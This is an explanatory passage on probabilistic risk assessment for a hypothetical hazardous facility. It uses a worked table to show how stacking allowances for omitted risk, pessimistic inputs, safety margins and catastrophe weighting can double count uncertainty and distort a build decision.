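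The table shows what happens if the allowances accumulate. A large release would cost $2 trillion.

| Allowances included | Risk, per million per year | Loss counted per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $2 million |
| Omitted risk | 6 | $12 million |
| Omitted risk and pessimistic inputs | 16.4 | $32.8 million |
| The same, with a margin of 4 | 82 | $164 million |
| The same, with catastrophic losses counted three times | 82 | $492 million |

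If the facility brings $40 million a year in benefits after its other costs, it is worth building at a counted loss of $12 million but far from worth building at $492 million.

Several of these allowances overlap. NASA's margins cover both unknown and underappreciated risks, so adding such a margin to an estimate that already includes an allowance for omitted risk counts missed pathways twice. It also counts underappreciated pathways twice if the engineer has already used pessimistic inputs. Two allowances can both raise the estimate without overlapping, however. An assessor with evidence that the listed probabilities are too low should correct them and still add the omitted risk.

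The same test applies to the strict decision rule. Counting a catastrophic loss three times can be reasonable if the regulator thinks losing a city is more than 200,000 times as bad as losing one person. This would raise the counted loss from $12 million to $36 million, and the facility would still be just worth building. But if the regulator chose the multiplier because the team might have missed something, the estimate already accounts for that doubt by including omitted risk, and the multiplier should be lower.

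An assessor can avoid most double counting by starting with best estimates and listing each allowance separately, with the uncertainty it is meant to cover. The regulator can then apply any extra weight for catastrophes once, at the end.

A company would go too far if it claimed that its pessimistic inputs already cover whatever it missed. Ord and colleagues warn that conservative inputs are not enough, because they don't protect against a wrong theory, a wrong model or a mistake in the calculation. At the facility, the pessimistic figure of 10.8 in a million for overfilling happens to exceed the 4.4 in a million that results from the shared power supply. But it would not show that the facility needs a back-up battery, and it would include no allowance for types of accident that aren't on the list.
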